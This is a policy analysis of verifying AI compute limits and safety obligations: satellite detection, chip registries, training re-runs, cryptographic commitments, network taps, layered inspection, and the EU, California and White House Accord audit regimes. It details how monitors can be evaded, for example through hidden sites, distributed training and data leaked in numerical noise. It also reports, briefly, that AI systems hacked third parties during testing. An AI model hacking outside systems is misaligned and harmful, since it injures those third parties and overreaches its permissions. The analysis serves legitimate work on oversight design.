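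If their failures are independent, three methods that each have a 50 per cent chance of finding a site will together find it 87.5 per cent of the time. For small sites, the failures are probably not independent. A facility with a hundred chips has ordinary cooling, an ordinary electricity bill and purchase history, and a handful of staff, so if one method misses it, the others will probably miss it too.

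### What this means for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP

Suppose a facility has 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, and training achieves 40 per cent of that:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second

10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days

This is roughly the speed of an H100 when it calculates with 16-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers, which Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs use, an H100 is about twice as fast and the run would take two weeks. (The earlier example took 29 days with only 5,000 chips because it assumed the higher speed.)

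Within a month, the smallest facility that satellites can reliably detect could reach 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A facility a tenth of that size would take less than ten months, and from above it would look like any other building with a few chillers on the roof.

Hidden sites are a smaller problem for the EU's present law, because a provider that sells a model has revealed that the model exists. The Commission has to check the compute figure but doesn't have to search for the building. Hidden sites matter much more for models that a developer keeps secret and for outright bans. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals with a hard ceiling on training, one at 10^24 FLOP, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. At the 16-bit speed, a year-long run needs about 80 chips to reach 10^24 FLOP, 800 to reach 10^25, 8,000 to reach 10^26 and 80,000 to reach 10^27. Satellites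 could therefore provide much of the evidence needed to enforce a ceiling of 10^27, and 10^26 is near the limit of what they can support. To enforce a ceiling of 10^25 or lower, a verifier would have to rely mainly on chip records and informants.

Whether anyone would train a model for a whole year depends on how fast the field is moving. Rahman uses a formula for the longest run worth starting:

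T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

Here g_H, g_S and g_I are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. A run longer than T is pointless because a rival who starts later with better chips, better methods and more money will overtake it. At current growth rates, T is about four and a half months. With the much slower growth that Rahman assumes under a strict international agreement, T rises to about two years. An agreement that slowed AI down would therefore make small, slow, hidden runs more worthwhile.

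To rule out such a run, a verifier would have to leave no room for 1,000 hidden chips in a stock of 20.2 million, which means accounting for 99.995 per cent of them. If gathered in one place, the million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain untraced could reach 10^25 FLOP in about seven hours. The stock is also growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026.

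Even incomplete records can limit the size of a hidden project relative to everyone else's. A million chips is about 5 per cent of the stock. That is fairly reassuring if the worry is that a cheat will overtake developers who are free to keep training, but much less so if the agreement is meant to stop anyone from reaching a fixed level of capability.

### Does frontier training still need large, visible sites?

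A developer that wants to compete at the frontier needs a data centre large enough for satellites to detect reliably. According to Epoch AI, the largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, draws 1,246 MW and has the computing power of 1.475 million H100s. Its power draw is about 125 times the level at which satellite detection becomes reliable. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the power record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

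The compute needed for any given capability is falling, however. Rahman cites an estimate that training methods become three times more efficient each year. If that continues, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today will take about 10^24 in two years and 4 × 10^23 in three. A training run that occupies 10,000 chips for a month today would need only about 1,000 in two years, well below the number satellites can reliably detect. Training runs for older but dangerous capabilities may therefore become easy to hide even while frontier runs are easy to see. Scher and colleagues propose restricting research on better algorithms as well as large training runs. Such research leaves much less physical evidence than a data centre, so their agreement would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to verify that the research restrictions are followed.

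Distributed training also weakens the premise. In ordinary training, thousands of chips exchange data constantly over very fast connections, which is why developers put them in one place. Newer methods need far less communication, so chips at separate sites can train the same model over ordinary internet connections. Rahman simulated training on sites that each stay below 16 H100-equivalents, the threshold above which Scher and colleagues would require registration. The simulation reached 10^24 FLOP with $1.6 million of hardware, 10^25 with $31 million and 10^26 with $3.8 billion. At 10^25 FLOP, distributed training costs about three times as much as training in one place.

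These totals make distributed training look more effective than it is, because much of the computation is wasted. By Rahman's quality adjustment, the distributed run of 10^26 FLOP would produce a model only as good as one from an ordinary run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly what OpenAI's GPT-4 took in 2023. With today's algorithms, that model would still be much better than GPT-4, but worse than one trained with 10^26 FLOP in a single data centre. The simulation also goes far beyond anything demonstrated, since the largest published distributed run used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twentieth of the EU's threshold. Rahman considers the basic finding robust but the exact figures very uncertain above 10^26 FLOP.

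Rahman also rated possible countermeasures. Monitoring internet traffic scores very low because the traffic is encrypted and modest in volume. A chip registry with location checks scores high against private groups and medium against states. Whistleblower programmes score high against private groups but low against states. Short-notice inspections and a limit on the memory an unregistered site may have score medium against both groups and states. Rahman estimates that the memory limit would raise the cost of a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP by about half. These ratings are judgements, and nobody has tried the measures against an actual network.

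Rahman's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has published a more optimistic follow-up. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that an agreement would begin by locating a very large share of existing chips, which would leave few for a secret network. It also argues that such a network would need tens of thousands of sites, and that its operators could not be sure that every visiting technician would keep it secret. Baker and colleagues make a similar point about the number of accomplices. This argument is good for very large networks, but the network in Rahman's simulation needs far fewer sites, and correspondingly fewer people, to reach 10^25 FLOP. MIRI's paper also assumes that so many existing chips can be located, the step that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to fail first.

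Most of these proposals concern specialised AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics cards out of their analysis, though they expect hardware progress and low-communication training to make such cards more useful for large runs. Nobody has yet trained a frontier model on them. If that became practical, the concentrated supply chain would help much less, because a registry would have to track cards sold to the public.

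## Checking what declared data centres compute

Once inspectors know where a data centre is, they still have to find out what its chips compute, which they cannot do by looking at the hardware. Power readings give a rough estimate of the total work done. But Harack and colleagues note that detailed readings from inside the building are not yet enough to reliably distinguish one kind of job from another, even when the operator makes no attempt to disguise it. To learn more, inspectors need evidence from the computation itself, but the code, data and weights that would provide it are secret.

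Most proposals avoid this problem with cryptographic commitments. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, which is 256 bits long for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same string, and changing even one bit of the file gives a different one. Cryptographers have published no practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 string or to recover an unpredictable file from its string. A developer can therefore send the verifier a hash of its weights today without handing over the weights. If the developer has to produce the weights next year, the verifier hashes the file it receives and compares the two strings, so the developer cannot substitute a different file undetected.

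### Re-running samples of the training

In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed a scheme that anticipated much of the later work. Chips would occasionally log a hash of the weights in their memory. The developer would keep and commit to a record of the training run, containing the code, the data and saved snapshots of the weights. The verifier would compare the chips' logs with this record, then choose some stretches of the run at random and repeat the training from one snapshot to check whether it produced the next. If the developer had secretly used other data, the re-run would produce different weights.

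Suppose a developer declares a run of 10^25 FLOP on 10,000 chips, which takes about 29 days at the lower speed used for hidden sites. By the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D, this could be a model with 400 billion weights trained on about 4.2 trillion tokens. If the developer saves 1,000 snapshots, one every 42 minutes, each stretch between snapshots takes 10^22 FLOP. Re-running 30 stretches uses 3 per cent of the original compute and takes about nine days on 1,000 chips. The verifier has a 96 per cent chance of picking at least one false stretch if a tenth of them are false, but only a 26 per cent chance if one in a hundred is.

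Shorter stretches give better odds for the same compute. With 10,000 snapshots, the same 3 per cent of compute covers 300 re-runs, which raises the odds from 26 to 95 per cent. But the developer has to store more data. A snapshot complete enough to resume training needs very roughly 14 bytes per weight, or 5.6 terabytes for this model, so 10,000 of them would fill about 2,000 large hard drives.

The scheme needs chips that keep accurate logs even though the party being checked owns them. It also needs somewhere to do the re-runs, since a developer will not hand its snapshots to a rival.

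### The two Oxford designs

An Oxford report by Harack and colleagues describes two ways to get a trustworthy log. One uses the confidential computing built into some recent chips. Such a chip holds a private key that is meant to be impossible to extract. It keeps data encrypted outside its protected memory, and it can hash the code it is about to run and sign the hash with its key, producing an attestation. A verifier who checks the attestation learns that a genuine chip ran the agreed program, provided the chip is sound. In the report's design, the chips also produce commitments to the input data, the output data and any code that the developer wants to keep hidden.

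The other design puts the verification into the network and leaves the AI chips unchanged. Devices on the cables copy the traffic for the developer to keep, and send the verifier a stream of hashes. Because they are off-chip, they work with old chips and with chips that the verifier distrusts. Chips that train a model together exchange enormous amounts of data, so tapping every link would be impractical. Harack and colleagues suggest placing the devices at the edge of the data centre or of each "pod", a group of dozens to hundreds of chips that work on the same task.

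In both designs, the evidence goes to a neutral data centre that the parties build, maintain and guard together and use only for sensitive checks. The developer sends the real data there in encrypted form, and the verifier sends its tests. The machines first confirm that the data match the earlier commitments, then run the tests and release the results without revealing either party's secrets to the other.

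The commitments are useful only if no data can bypass the devices that make them. Inspectors would therefore check the building against its plans and the hardware against a list, and then monitor the doors and equipment with cameras and other sensors. Much of this would reveal few of the developer's secrets, because a camera pointed at a sealed rack does not show what the rack computes. A "digital perimeter" would cover the data connections. The operator could cut the data centre off from all networks, commit to everything that crosses the boundary, or encrypt all output so that nobody can read it without keys from both parties.

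No existing system does all this. Confidential computing is the more mature starting point, while Harack and colleagues see many open questions about how difficult and expensive the network hardware would be at scale. Both designs can test only rules that a computer can apply to data. Neither can by itself account for a computation that uses outside tools such as the internet, which is a serious gap for models that learn by browsing the web.

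### Checking without a jointly trusted chip

An attestation can be trusted only if the chip that signs it has not been compromised. Harack and colleagues consider it infeasible to verify the entire structure of a leading-edge chip after manufacture, and the techniques that might do so would destroy it. Inspectors could take apart a random sample and rely on the rest, but they might not recognise sabotage in the chips they examined. The working draft *a system overview for near term low trust ии compute* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a flaw that researchers created by changing only the distribution of impurities in the silicon. It adds no circuitry and is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. A commenter on the draft replied that statistical tests of the chip's random numbers would expose this flaw. That is a fair point, but a verifier also has to worry about flaws that nobody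 has published.

The problem is worst between states. China has little reason to accept a signature from an American company's chip as proof of what an American data centre did. Harack and colleagues propose that the parties jointly make simple verification devices. Older factories could produce them, because a network device does not need the most advanced circuits. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) try to remove the need for any processor that both sides trust.

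Their device sits where traffic enters and leaves the data centre. One part overwrites the fields in each data packet, such as port numbers, that a cheat could use to carry a hidden message. It also sends the packets out on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries as little information as possible. Another part, which the verifier supplies, hashes the packets' contents and sends the hashes to the verifier over a separate optical fibre.

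The developer will suspect that the verifier's processor sends out more than hashes. A passive splitter on the fibre gives the developer a copy of the same light, so that it can recompute the hashes and check them. The developer also controls a stage that receives each hash and resends it at its own pace, which removes any message hidden in the timing. The verifier's processor monitors that stage through another splitter to check that it changes nothing. Each side also contributes to the random numbers that replace the packet fields. Both commit to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two, so neither side can bias the result. Each party has to trust only its own electronics and some simple optical parts that both can inspect.

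Cankaya and colleagues have simulated the device in Python but have not built it. The simulation handled about 39 megabits per second. They estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips answering users' requests would send out about 40 gigabytes (320 gigabits) per second, roughly 8,000 times as much. They argue that hardware can close the gap, because other researchers have built packet-cleaning devices that run at 100 gigabits per second. They also calculate that hashing 410 gigabits per second would take up about 13 per cent of a programmable chip that costs around $4,000.

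Storage looks affordable too. The developer would have to keep 1,260 petabytes a year on deliberately wasteful assumptions, with every token in its own packet. The drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre. The verifier would hold 200 petabytes of hashes, or far less if each hash covered many packets.

Leakage through a model's answers is a bigger problem. A verifier who re-runs an answer has to tolerate small numerical differences, and a developer can hide data in them. The best estimate that Cankaya and colleagues found is about 0.1 bits per token. With 200,000 chips at full load, this adds up to 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Faked hardware failures would leak only about a kilobit a day. If re-runs matched exactly, a developer could no longer hide data in the numerical differences.

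The paper deals with clusters that serve users. A cluster that only trains models sends out very little apart from the finished weights, so there are few outputs in which to hide anything. But nearly all the traffic that needs checking stays inside the cluster, where a device at the boundary cannot monitor it. According to Cankaya's draft, monitoring training would require either a perimeter around the whole cluster or taps on the very fast internal links, probably checking random samples of the traffic. Runs spread over several data centres are harder still to monitor, because the links between the sites carry a great deal of data and are difficult to secure. Cankaya regards such runs as an edge case, arguing that future sites will be large enough to train a model alone, and suggests starting with inference and auditing finished models until checks on training are ready.

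### One declared run, step by step

Take the run of 10^25 FLOP again. Suppose an agreement caps training at that amount and bans certain biological sequences from training data.

Before training starts, inspectors go through the building, count the chips, trace the cables and install sensors. They learn the size and layout of the site, but not what is inside the chips or whether the developer has another building.

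The developer then sends hashes of its code, training data and starting weights to the verifier. The hashes are short strings that reveal nothing about the contents of these files. At this point the developer has not shown that it will use the files or that the data comply with the ban.

During the next 29 days, the verifier receives a hash of every snapshot and of the traffic at the boundary, along with coarse power-use figures. It can see when the chips are busy and roughly how much they compute, which a company might not want its competitors to know. The hashes prevent the developer from changing its records later, but they don't show that the records are true, because the hash of a false record looks like any other.

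When the run is over, the verifier picks stretches of it at random. The developer encrypts the snapshots, data and code for those stretches and sends them to the neutral data centre, where machines decrypt them, check them against the hashes and repeat the training. The verifier learns only whether each stretch matched. The stretches outside the sample remain unproven, although the developer could not have known which ones those would be.

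The neutral data centre also searches the training data for the banned sequences. The search takes little compute compared with training, so it can cover all 4.2 trillion tokens. The verifier supplies the list of sequences, which the developer never sees. The search could still miss a sequence that the developer has disguised. Afterwards the data centre deletes the developer's files, and the developer needs evidence of the deletion.

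All these checks can succeed even if the same chips also did other work. To rule that out, the verifier has to account for the chips' whole capacity. Suppose the developer reports that training achieved 40 per cent of peak speed when the chips worked at 45 per cent. Over 29 days, the difference is 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP, more than the strictest proposed ceiling allows for an entire training run. Catching this would require a way to calculate the best speed a given job can reach on a given cluster, which Baker and colleagues list among the problems that researchers still have to solve.

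Even very good accounting would miss small jobs. The fine-tuning run that strips a model of its safeguards, about 4 × 10^21 FLOP in the earlier example, would occupy this cluster for 17 minutes. If the verifier's accounts were accurate to within 1 per cent, 25 such runs could fit within the margin of error. The boundary device may help, because the altered model has to leave the building to be of much use outside it, and the developer would have to explain the traffic. But a cheat could do the same job on eight chips elsewhere, so these methods do little to enforce rules about model changes that need little computation.

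### When a re-run does not match

Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the answer. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits gets 1.00 when it adds 0.004 to 1.00, and still gets 1.00 when it adds another 0.004. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.01. In training, thousands of chips add numbers in an order that may vary from one run to the next, and each difference affects every later step.

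If the verifier restarts from a saved snapshot, differences build up over at most 42 minutes instead of 29 days. The verifier could also accept near matches, but any tolerance makes some cheating possible. It is better to make the computation repeat exactly. Cankaya's draft proposes that the developer avoid operations whose result depends on which chip finishes first, and record whatever else affects the order of addition, such as how the software groups the data. A different machine could then reproduce the arithmetic.

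A commenter on the draft objected that exact repetition is a much larger demand than it sounds. All the software, including suppliers' closed code, has to behave identically every time, and any update may break this. The commenter added that the burden would also fall on honest developers and encourage them to move serious work to unmonitored chips. Cankaya answered that exact repetition under fixed conditions is already normal for inference, and pointed to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose latest model has fully deterministic inference code. The commenter accepted this for inference but maintained the objection for training. That objection stands for now, because nobody in the exchange cited a demonstration on a frontier-scale training run.

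A failed match also doesn't reveal its cause, which could be a hidden job, a bug in the checking software or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. The agreement will collapse under false accusations if the verifier treats every mismatch as cheating, but routinely excusing mismatches would let a cheat hide among the errors. The draft argues that deterrence needs only a good chance of detection, because a state that cheats in secret loses a great deal if it is caught even once. That is plausible if an alarm can lead to a clear finding. The draft says the parties would have to agree in advance on a procedure for investigating alarms, but it does not specify one. Testing the system beforehand to learn its normal error rate would help.

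### Cost and leakage

The target in Cankaya's draft is a system that costs less than 10 per cent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. Re-running 3 per cent of all training needs about 3 per cent as many chips, so the scheme in the example meets the 10 per cent target. Storing 10,000 snapshots costs about €1 million at the €500 per drive that Cankaya and colleagues assume, while 10,000 H100s cost $250 million at the price used earlier for hidden sites. If developers have to make all their training repeatable, the resulting loss of speed may be the largest burden, but nobody has measured it.

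The risk of leaks is harder to estimate. The neutral data centre would handle the unencrypted weights of several rivals' best models, which makes it an extraordinary target. Harack and colleagues write that no civilian AI data centre is currently believed to withstand serious attacks by a capable state, and that reaching that level of security will take years of intense work. The draft instead keeps the re-runs at the developer's own site, in an isolated facility that could be as small as three racks of servers. The weights then never leave the premises, but the verifier has to rely on equipment in its rival's building. Three racks may also be too few to re-run training. With 72 chips each, at the speed assumed here, they would need about 32 hours to repeat one 42-minute stretch.

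The draft proposes a way to do the re-runs on fast chips that nobody trusts. A small, simple computer that one party trusts sends such a chip the inputs of a calculation, but not the result that the developer claimed, and then compares the chip's result with the claim. A sabotaged chip cannot fake a match because it never receives the claimed result. Each party runs its own version of this arrangement, and the two check each other's output.

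Even the commitments can leak data. If each hash covers a single token, the verifier can hash all 200,000 or so tokens that a model uses and find the one that matches. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one chip of the kind used to mine bitcoin could, in a month, recover any meaningful passage of fewer than about seven tokens from its hash. They recommend hashing at least ten tokens together. Power readings can leak data too. Harack and colleagues cite work in which a thousand readings per second revealed data from a chip using confidential computing, so the verifier should receive only total power use over longer periods.

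A zero-knowledge proof would avoid most of this. It proves mathematically that a computation was done correctly without revealing anything else about it, so the developer's data would never have to enter a shared facility. According to measurements cited in the draft, proving a single request to a model with 13 billion weights takes about 803 seconds on one chip. Computing the answer takes a small fraction of a second. The draft keeps such proofs as a fallback in case they come to require less computation.

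### Six layers, and why they should fail separately

Since every method so far has a weakness, Baker and colleagues propose using several at once. They draw on the literature and 18 expert interviews to describe six "layers" of verification. A full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself.

| Layer | What it relies on | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed logs of what each chip ran | The most detailed evidence | Requires trust in suppliers; insecure chips may need replacing |
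| Network taps | Data exchanged between chips | Can be added to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip |
| Analogue sensors | Power use and similar readings, with re-runs of declared work | Can be added to existing chips | Unsolved technical problems; probably needs separate trusted clusters |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who report violations | Simple and ready to use | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
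| Interviews | Inconsistencies between staff accounts | Simple, with precedents | Depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Spies, hacking and intercepted signals | May work without the other side's consent | Others cannot easily confirm the findings |

As with searches for hidden sites, combining layers helps most if they fail independently. A cheat with a 50% chance of getting past each of six independent layers gets past all of them 1 time in 64. But if the three technical layers fail together, and so do the three that depend on people, there are only two independent obstacles, and the cheat succeeds 1 time in 4.

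Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", which seems right about how they collect evidence. A flaw in a chip does not affect a power meter outside it, and neither affects whether an engineer talks. The layers are less independent in how they analyse the evidence. Network taps and analogue sensors may both send their data to the same trusted cluster, where one bug could compromise both. A government that frightens its engineers into silence also weakens both the whistleblower programme and the interviews. Designers can reduce the overlap. Cankaya's draft, for example, calls for the machines that check each other to come from different suppliers and share little code.

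The three layers that depend on people could start with little preparation, but Baker and colleagues expect the technical layers to remain open to circumvention until there is substantial progress on the problems they list. One of these problems is detecting code and data that a developer has designed to pass a partial re-run. A verifier may therefore have to rely mainly on the people-based layers for some years.

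### Dependence on cryptography

The technical layers also share their cryptography, which came into question on 2 December 2026. That day the NSA, the American signals-intelligence agency, and two other US government bodies said in a joint statement on advances in AI that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. They added that the discoveries do not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". They named no algorithm, so any conclusion about AI verification needs other evidence.

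Some of that evidence points to digital signatures. In guidance published the same day, the NSA told operators of sensitive government systems to find and remove several methods, including some widely used to sign software (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The guidance does not describe these methods as broken. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said the company had been briefed and that people should assume the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves (Tsai 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). These are the two main families of public-key cryptography, in which a private key signs and a public key lets anyone check the signature.

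Specialists disagree about how much can be inferred from the NSA's guidance. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda concluded from its list of algorithms that common 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, finds the list less informative because the larger algorithms it still allows were already in the NSA's earlier guidance.

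If signatures did fail, attestation would be affected most. Someone who could calculate a chip's private key from its public key could forge its statements without touching the chip, so a verifier could no longer tell a real log from an invented one. Software can switch to a new signature method fairly easily, but a key built into a chip may be impossible to change. The NSA, quoted by Matishak and Martin, warned that buyers who neglect quantum-resistant protection now may face "costly hardware replacement". Designs that rely on network taps are less exposed. In Cankaya and colleagues' design, the verifier receives the hashes over its own fibre and keeps them as they arrive, so nobody can replace an old commitment by forging a signature later.

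Hash-based commitments themselves look safer because they do not use RSA or elliptic curves. Matishak and Martin's account of the guidance does not mention hash functions, but that omission does not show that they are safe. A practical attack on SHA-256 would undermine nearly every design described here, because a developer could then commit to one record and later produce another.

The link to the neutral data centre needs new encryption before the other parts do, because a spy can record a model's weights in transit and keep the recording until someone breaks the encryption. The weights may still be worth reading years later, whereas a forged signature matters only if the forger can produce it while somebody still relies on it.

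The replacements are also open to some doubt. Shortly before the joint statement, Anthropic published research that it said lowers "long-term confidence in structured lattices", the mathematics behind several of the new standards, but has no practical consequences for today's systems. NIST (2026), the US agency that sets the standards, assessed the work and remains confident in the standards. A verification system could avoid both lattices and elliptic curves by using a NIST signature standard that depends only on hash functions, but its signatures would be much longer.

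Hurst argues that operators should make sure they can change algorithms again without an outage. That is hard to reconcile with Cankaya's draft proposal for AI verification, which calls for network taps with fixed logic because a device that nobody can reprogram is very hard to hack. If the taps' hash function ever fails, inspectors from both sides will have to go back into every data centre to replace the taps.

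## Checking whether frontier developers keep their safety obligations

Most of the rules that now bind frontier developers concern conduct, so inspectors would have trouble enforcing them even if they could account for every chip and training run. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), every provider of a general-purpose model in the EU must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks such as harmful manipulation and loss of human control. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

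### From published documents to adequate safeguards

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. This claim is easy to accept for some duties but doubtful for others.

Publication is the easiest duty to check. Anyone can see whether a large developer's website has the safety framework (a risk-management plan) that SB 53 requires. Checking that the company ran the tests it describes is harder, because the evidence is in internal records. An auditor with access can, however, repeat a few of the tests and compare the results.

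Incident reports raise the completeness problem again. A regulator can investigate a reported incident, but a developer that reports no incidents may have had none or may have kept quiet about some. Theft of model weights can also go unnoticed, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place. Brundage and colleagues cite at least two frontier companies that have lost AI research to theft and think there are probably many more cases the public does not know about. An inspector can examine access permissions and hire people to attempt a break-in, which tests the defences but cannot prove that the weights are still secret.

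The adequacy of a safeguard is the hardest thing to verify, because two competent experts can examine the same safeguard and disagree, and more access will not necessarily resolve their disagreement.

Outside readers can check some of this in the companies' own frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, compares the policies of twelve developers. All twelve include safeguards for released models and some form of accountability, and eleven cover securing model weights. Nine define capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company must add protections. Nine say when the company would halt a release, and eight say when it would halt development. Only seven commit to testing that draws out a model's full capabilities.

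These figures are counts of promises and don't show whether the companies kept them. An outsider scoring compliance could give credit for publishing and updating the documents, but a score for the security of model weights would mostly reflect how well the company described it.

The wording of a promise also affects whether anyone can check it. xAI's document lists procedures that the company "may utilize", and it is hard to see how the company could break that promise. OpenAI's document requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, so a verifier would first have to decide what is sufficient. Because SB 53 holds large developers to frameworks they write themselves, a vague framework is legally safer for the company than a precise one. The EU's Code of Practice, which providers can choose to follow to meet their duties under the AI Act, limits this problem by requiring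 signatories to define measurable risk levels, including at least one that the model has not reached.

A precise threshold can measure the wrong thing. METR notes that xAI and Magic, a smaller developer, rely more heavily than most on quantitative benchmarks. An auditor can check a benchmark score quickly, but the model may still be dangerous in a way the benchmark doesn't measure.

### What the European Commission can demand

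The EU's instrument gives the checker more access than any other now in use. The European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026) notes that only the Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models, while national authorities enforce those for AI systems. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict market access and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The higher figure applies, so the €15 million limit matters only for providers with a turnover below €500 million.

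Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can ask to evaluate a model through an application programming interface (API), the channel through which other programs send it requests. It can also ask for the source code, weights and hosting infrastructure, and for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The provider must ensure that technical limits do not materially impede the evaluation.

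The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, which helps keep the test questions secret.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with any AI provider over at least the previous twelve months. This may be awkward in such a small field, because people who can test frontier models often learned how by working for or with the companies that make them. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it sees a serious risk and an apparent breach.

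In principle, the Commission can see nearly everything it knows to ask for. It began by requesting documents and answers. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models that pose systemic risk. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, describes supervision before August as very cooperative and takes the requests as a sign that the AI Office now expects the paperwork to be ready.

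The Commission has a harder time learning what companies have not told it. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the July break-in at Hugging Face from a company's blog post, according to Gao's (2026) report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The AI Office has since opened separate channels for complaints from the public, complaints from firms that build on a provider's model, and confidential tips from people who work with providers. These channels are the Commission's best protection against missing unreported problems, because a unit with a few dozen staff cannot inspect every company.

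### California's reliance on disclosure

SB 53 gives the state much less to inspect. In *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment study on implementing the law, Singer and colleagues explain that early rules may lock in bad policies and late ones may leave the public exposed. The law therefore lets companies design their own risk management but requires them to disclose evidence that can inform later rules. Singer and colleagues also think government bodies should verify what companies say, and conclude that California still has to strengthen its evaluation capacity and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

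*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation before the law took effect, says that companies are legally bound by their commitments but that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. It says enforcement therefore depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of California's Attorney General. Whistleblowers may be a weaker source than they seem, because late amendments narrowed the group of people the law protects, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025).

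The Hugging Face break-in was an early test of the reporting duty. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to the state, the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report. Under the statute, a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Better verification would not have helped, since OpenAI could comply fully without filing anything. A lack of incident reports in California is therefore poor evidence that nothing serious has happened. The break-in was not the only such case. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) lists disclosures over the summer that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each hacked third parties during testing.

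California is slowly adding outside checks. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes a law that creates a class of state-approved auditors. A developer may hire one, and the audit is then relevant, but not decisive, if someone sues the company over harm from its AI. The state has until May 2027 to publish criteria for approving these auditors. A second law requires AI auditors to register from 2029. Neither law requires developers to be audited. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend by mid-November whether and how to make independent verification mandatory.

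### Auditors under the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of safety commitments that *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as voluntary. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, with further dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

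It is easy to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but the audit's value depends on what the auditor may examine, who chooses and pays the auditor, and who can read the result. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that AI safety claims still rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or on assessors they select. An auditor hired under the Accord could easily be one of those company-selected assessors. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed outside assessment system could miss the most important risks or protect AI companies more than it protects people.

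The four AI Assurance Levels offer a way to judge such an audit. In work led by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), Brundage and colleagues specify what the auditor sees at each level and what would still go undetected.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor sees | What the audit can find | What it would miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an API; limited internal information | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
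| 2 | Months at least | Some model internals, samples of logs, compute records, staff from several departments | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Undisclosed training runs; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years | All models, the training data and relevant internal messages | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Compromised monitoring equipment; tampered hardware; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
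| 4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records from all computing hardware; unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

A level 1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing through an API turned up no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A level 2 auditor could conclude that it had reproduced the company's own tests and that the company had followed its release procedure for a particular model. The second conclusion is much more useful for verification because it concerns what the company did, but it takes months to reach.

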